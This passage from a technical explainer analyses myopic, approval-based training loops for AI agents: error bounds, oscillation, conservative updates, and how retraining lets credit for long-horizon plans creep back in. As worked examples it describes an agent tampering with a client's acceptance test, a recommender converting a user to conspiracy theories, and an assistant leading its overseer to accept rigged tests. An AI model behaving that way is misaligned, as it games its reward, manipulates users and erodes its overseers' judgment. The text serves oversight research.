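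Suppose that in every round the forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of the newest agent's true action values, $Q^{\pi_k}$. Let $\Delta_k$ be the largest gap in any state between the optimal value and the value of the agent from round $k$. In some state $s$, let $b$ be the action that the next agent takes. With the current agent carrying on afterward, the best action is worth at least $V^*(s) - \gamma\Delta_k$, and the errors can make $b$ at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than that:

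$$Q^{\pi_k}(s,b) \ge V^*(s) - \gamma\Delta_k - 2\varepsilon.$$

But the next agent carries on after $b$, and it can be worse than the current one by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, as the comparison with the base policy showed. This starts one step later, so it costs at most $\gamma$ times that amount. Adding the pieces gives

$$\Delta_{k+1} \le \gamma\Delta_k + 2\varepsilon + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \gamma\Delta_k + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

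Each round multiplies the old gap by $\gamma$ and can add a fixed amount, so in the long run the gap is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the overseer forecasts state values, $\gamma\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ and the bound becomes $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this bound is 760, compared with 38 for a single step from a forecast of the optimal values.

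The comparison slightly understates the case for the loop, because the 38 requires an overseer who knows to within 1 what perfect play would achieve, whereas the loop requires only forecasts of what the current agent would achieve.

For a task of $H$ undiscounted steps, the same argument limits the loss to $H(H+1)\varepsilon$ after $H$ rounds. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 over 100 steps then requires a forecast error of about 0.000005, roughly 50 times smaller than the error allowed for one step from a forecast of the optimum.

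Munos's average-error bounds for this loop still include a factor of the horizon squared. It also becomes harder to measure the error on the states the agent will visit, because each round can lead the agent to new ones. In Scherrer's comparison, the coefficient for the ordinary loop has to account for every state that any sequence of policies could reach.

### A task that reaches the limit

The loss can come close to the limit of 760. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, describe a task from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's book in which this happens. The states form a numbered row. Nothing happens in state 1. In every other state, the agent can move down one place without penalty or stay and receive a penalty. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the penalty is 1.9 in state 2, 3.7 in state 3, and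 close to 38 far along the row. Under the best policy, the agent always moves, so every state is worth 0.

The initial agent always moves. Round 1 goes as in the earlier two-state task, so the agent can get stuck in state 2 and lose 38. In round 2, the overseer correctly sees that the current agent gets stuck in state 2, so moving there from state 3 has a true value of −36.1, while staying in state 3 for one step and then moving is worth −38. Errors of 1 on each of the two states close that gap, and the new agent stays in state 3 forever, losing 74. It no longer gets stuck in state 2, but this doesn't help because it never leaves state 3. The state where the agent gets stuck keeps moving along the row in this way, and the loss is 305 after 10 rounds and about 700 after 50.

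The damage comes from a mismatch. Each forecast assumes that the current agent takes over after one step, but in practice the newest agent stays in charge. Scherrer and Lesner remove the mismatch by running the agents in rotation. The newest agent acts first, then its predecessor, and so on through the last $m$ agents before the newest takes over again. The overseer forecasts the results of this whole rotation. The long-run limit falls to

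$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)},$$

which is 760 for $m = 1$, 168 for $m = 5$ and 59 for $m = 20$, and approaches 38 as $m$ grows. If we run the agents from the row of states in this order, the newest pays its penalty once and the older ones then walk down to state 1.

Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, extend the result to methods that only partly update the forecast in each round, and show that the bound for these methods is also tight. Rotating among $m$ agents requires storing and running all of them. Scherrer and Lesner also note that if the rotation includes every agent since the start, a round can reduce performance even with exact forecasts.

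### Why the loop may never settle

With exact forecasts, the agent improves every round until it is optimal. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies, so this process must end. If forecast errors can make the agent's policy worse in some rounds, the agent can return to an earlier policy and repeat the same sequence of policies.

Suppose the thorough finish in the software task doesn't exist, so that delivering is worth 4 and reworking 3. The overseer tends to notice faults in whatever the agent is doing. While the agent delivers early, the overseer hears the client's complaints and rates delivering at 3.4 and reworking at 3.6. The next agent reworks and earns 3. Now the overseer sees the faults in patched versions and rates both options correctly, so the next agent delivers again. The agent's return alternates between 4 and 3 forever, although no forecast is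 off by more than 0.6.

Forecasts from a trained model can cause the same problem. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) attributes oscillation and even divergence to errors in approximating values, and notes that unlimited data does not eliminate them.

Part of the problem is that a greedy step can turn a tiny change in the forecast into a complete change of behaviour. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two states, where the agent can stay or switch. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. The agent goes to whichever state has the higher forecast and stays there, even if the forecasts differ by only 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.95$, from either starting state, the value of going to the rewarding state is 19 higher than the value of going to the other. Scherrer and colleagues use this example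 to prove that, for methods that partly update the forecast, no measure of distance exists under which every round brings two different forecasts closer together.

### Changing the agent slowly

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration repeats their small steps toward the greedy policy. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that small steps help because forecasts made for one policy are good estimates for another if the two lead to similar states, as similar policies do.

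In the cycling example, smaller steps would replace the jumps between 3 and 4 with gradual movement, but they wouldn't correct the overseer. A stopping rule can do more. Two errors of 0.6 can create an apparent advantage of up to 1.2. If the loop ignores any advantage smaller than that, the delivering agent doesn't change, since the overseer prefers reworking by only 0.2. An agent that starts out reworking doesn't change either, because the correct preference for delivering, 1, is also below 1.2. The loop therefore settles on whichever behavior it started with.

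In Scherrer's comparison, the guarantee for conservative policy iteration can be arbitrarily better than the guarantee for the ordinary loop, because it needs test cases to cover only the states the best policy visits. But the number of rounds grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ now means the average shortfall of each greedy step. Ignoring constants, a shortfall of 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.95$ requires about 9,500 rounds instead of 92. A human overseer could not make fresh forecasts for 9,500 rounds.

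Scherrer recommends a compromise that takes full greedy steps but uses each new agent only for the first action, the previous agent for the second, and so on. This method has a guarantee almost as good as the conservative one and needs about as few rounds as the ordinary loop, but designers have to keep every agent they have trained. Scherrer also considers Kakade and Langford's prescribed step size too cautious in practice and suggests searching for a good one or fixing a small value.

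Teams that train neural networks can't count on these guarantees. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration*, neither conservative nor safe policy iteration has a version that is guaranteed to improve the policy at every step when values are approximated.

### The loop can undo the myopic restriction

Each round of training is myopic, but the loop as a whole can find multi-step plans. In the software task, three myopic rounds found the same three-step plan that ordinary reinforcement learning finds.

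*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about recommender systems. A typical system predicts a long-term result for each item it could show, such as how long the user will keep watching in that session, and shows the item with the highest prediction. The company then collects data on what happened, retrains the predictor and deploys the system again. Choosing the top prediction is a greedy step, and retraining on the results produces a new forecast of the latest system's values. If the predictions are accurate enough, the procedure converges to the policy that ordinary reinforcement learning would find. Carroll and colleagues had heard that some practitioners knew this, but had not found the argument in print.

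They conclude that the horizon of such a system is the longest horizon in the metrics it predicts, however short-sighted each choice looks.

In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who at first hates them and gives the system −100. Once they have converted him, every further one earns 100. Suppose that leaving an unconverted Bob alone earns 0, and that the system starts out showing no conspiracy theories to anyone. Showing Bob a single conspiracy theory and then returning to normal is worse than leaving him alone, so the round 1 system still leaves him alone. But it learns to keep showing conspiracy theories to users who already believe them. After retraining, the predictor has data on the rewards from doing this, and the forecast for converting Bob becomes −100 + 100 + 100 and so on. This is positive if at least three recommendations remain,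 so the round 2 system then converts him.

Carroll and colleagues caution that long-term results are hard to predict, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder items to add variety. The recursion above also guarantees only that, with errors of a fixed size, the loop comes within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the optimum. The example depends on some users already believing, just as round 2 of the software task depends on knowing what happens at Third.

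Learning from results also has benefits. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only the next click always chooses that headline, while one that also considers later effects doesn't. An overseer who never looks at results can't discover harms that nobody predicted.

### Which part of the loop lets outcomes in

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to build the approval reward, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They don't settle which one strikes the best balance in practice, but they expect the second row of this table to be the right choice in many cases.

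| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Where outcomes enter | What the agent may still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task after this action | Nowhere | The overseer's judgment of the single step |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Nowhere | The same |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Only as the predictor expects them | Hacks that the predictor foresees and prices in without mentioning |
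| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | Through the overseer's run | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and judges the result | Through the agent's simulated run | Most hacks that work in the simulator |
| Plays everything out in reality and computes what ordinary reinforcement learning would | Completely | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning could find |

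The prediction market is the least obvious case. Traders betting on the loan task from the earlier experiments might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality. They would bid up the expected reward without saying why, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack.

A team can move down this table between rounds without deciding to. Suppose it starts in the second row, and before each new round the overseer looks up what earlier agents scored and adjusts the forecasts. Each rating still satisfies Farquhar and colleagues' rule that approval must not depend on what happens after the action, because the scores come from earlier agents. But the forecasts now track measured outcomes, so the method behaves more and more like those in the bottom rows.

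In the version of the software task where the 10 comes from tampering with the client's acceptance test, tampering takes one step at Third and is rewarded immediately, so a myopic agent that reaches Third learns to tamper in any version of the training. The danger is that credit for tampering moves back to Second and then to Start. If the overseer sees a score of 10 for runs from Third and raises the forecast for redesigning to match, the agent reworks, redesigns and tampers by round 3. If the overseer examines how the agent finishes, recognizes the tampering and rates redesigning below patching, the agent keeps delivering for 4. It also keeps delivering if the overseer checks nothing and keeps assuming a quick finish.

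Updating the forecast with the measured score gives earlier steps credit for setting up a later hack. Updating the assumption about who will continue the task has this effect only if the overseer values the agent's future behaviour by that score. The score can influence an overseer unintentionally, for instance if they notice over the months that redesigned projects tend to score well and come to favour redesigning without knowing why.

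If the overseer uses scores to revise its forecasts $n$ times, credit can propagate back $n$ decisions even though each round optimizes only one. Designers who limit the optimization window therefore have to count rounds as well as steps.

### Improving the overseer with the agent's help

The overseer's foresight can also improve without any record of outcomes. Christiano's capability amplification proposal uses the current agent as an assistant. It treats careful reasoning as a short-term task that people can supervise, then runs that reasoning for longer to get better judgments.

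*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post, compares this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program learns to guess which move it will eventually choose and to predict who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of search guided by both predictions, then plays the move that the search favours. Training then teaches the program to match its guess to the result of the search. The improved guess makes the next search stronger, and the program is trained again to match the new result.

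Amplification replaces the search with many calls to the agent. To rate redesigning at Second, the overseer could ask one copy of the agent what would remain afterward, another how it would finish at Third, and another whether the client would be happy with that. An overseer who has only finished quickly can then forecast 10 before anyone has tried the plan. Training on the better forecasts gives a better assistant for the next round. The values at Start can again go 3, 4, 4, 10, but this time no forecast uses a measured score.

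Such a loop improves the forecasts only under certain conditions, and a simple model shows how demanding they are. Let $E_k$ be the assisted overseer's largest error about optimal state values in round $k$. If the overseer looks one step ahead and relies on last round's estimates after that, discounting shrinks the old error by $\gamma$. Asking the questions, combining the answers and retraining the assistant all introduce new errors, say up to $e$ in total. Scherrer and Lesner use the same recursion for a related algorithm:

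$$E_{k+1} \le \gamma E_k + e, \quad\text{so in the long run}\quad E \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

A round is certain to improve the forecasts only if $e < (1-\gamma)E_k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the new errors have to stay below 5 percent of the existing ones. If $e = 0.1$, an overseer who starts with an error of 10 ends up near 2 or better, but one who starts at 1 may get worse. If each round looks ten steps ahead, the old error shrinks to about 60 percent of its size, so the new errors only have to stay below about 40 percent of the old ones. The long-run limit for $e = 0.1$ then falls from 2 to 0.25.

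The new errors also stay small in Go because every game ends with a winner. In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, which gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that copies of an assistant consulting each other don't have. Another agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable.

Looking further ahead corrects the overseer's mistakes about consequences, but not about what is good. If the overseer sees nothing wrong with a rigged acceptance test, that error enters every round as part of $e$. Christiano's main condition is therefore that amplification must preserve alignment, so that the stronger system has the same goals as the weaker one. He doubts that searching for ways to reach a simple goal in the real world would meet this condition, but hopes that letting a well-meaning agent think for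 longer would. The training that turns slow, assisted judgments into fast ones could also introduce unwanted behaviour, which one reader considered the hardest part of the scheme.

The overseer's standards can also drift. Carroll and colleagues warn that regularly relearning what a person wants may not undo an AI system's influence, because someone whose preferences have shifted may ask to stay that way. An assistant that explains why rigged tests are normal practice could lead the overseer who rates it in the next round to accept them. The forecasts would then look accurate by the new standard. Designers could test for drift by having overseers rate again, without assistance, some cases they rated before the loop began. Different ratings might mean that the overseers have learned something, so someone who hasn't worked with the assistant would have to judge which ratings are better.
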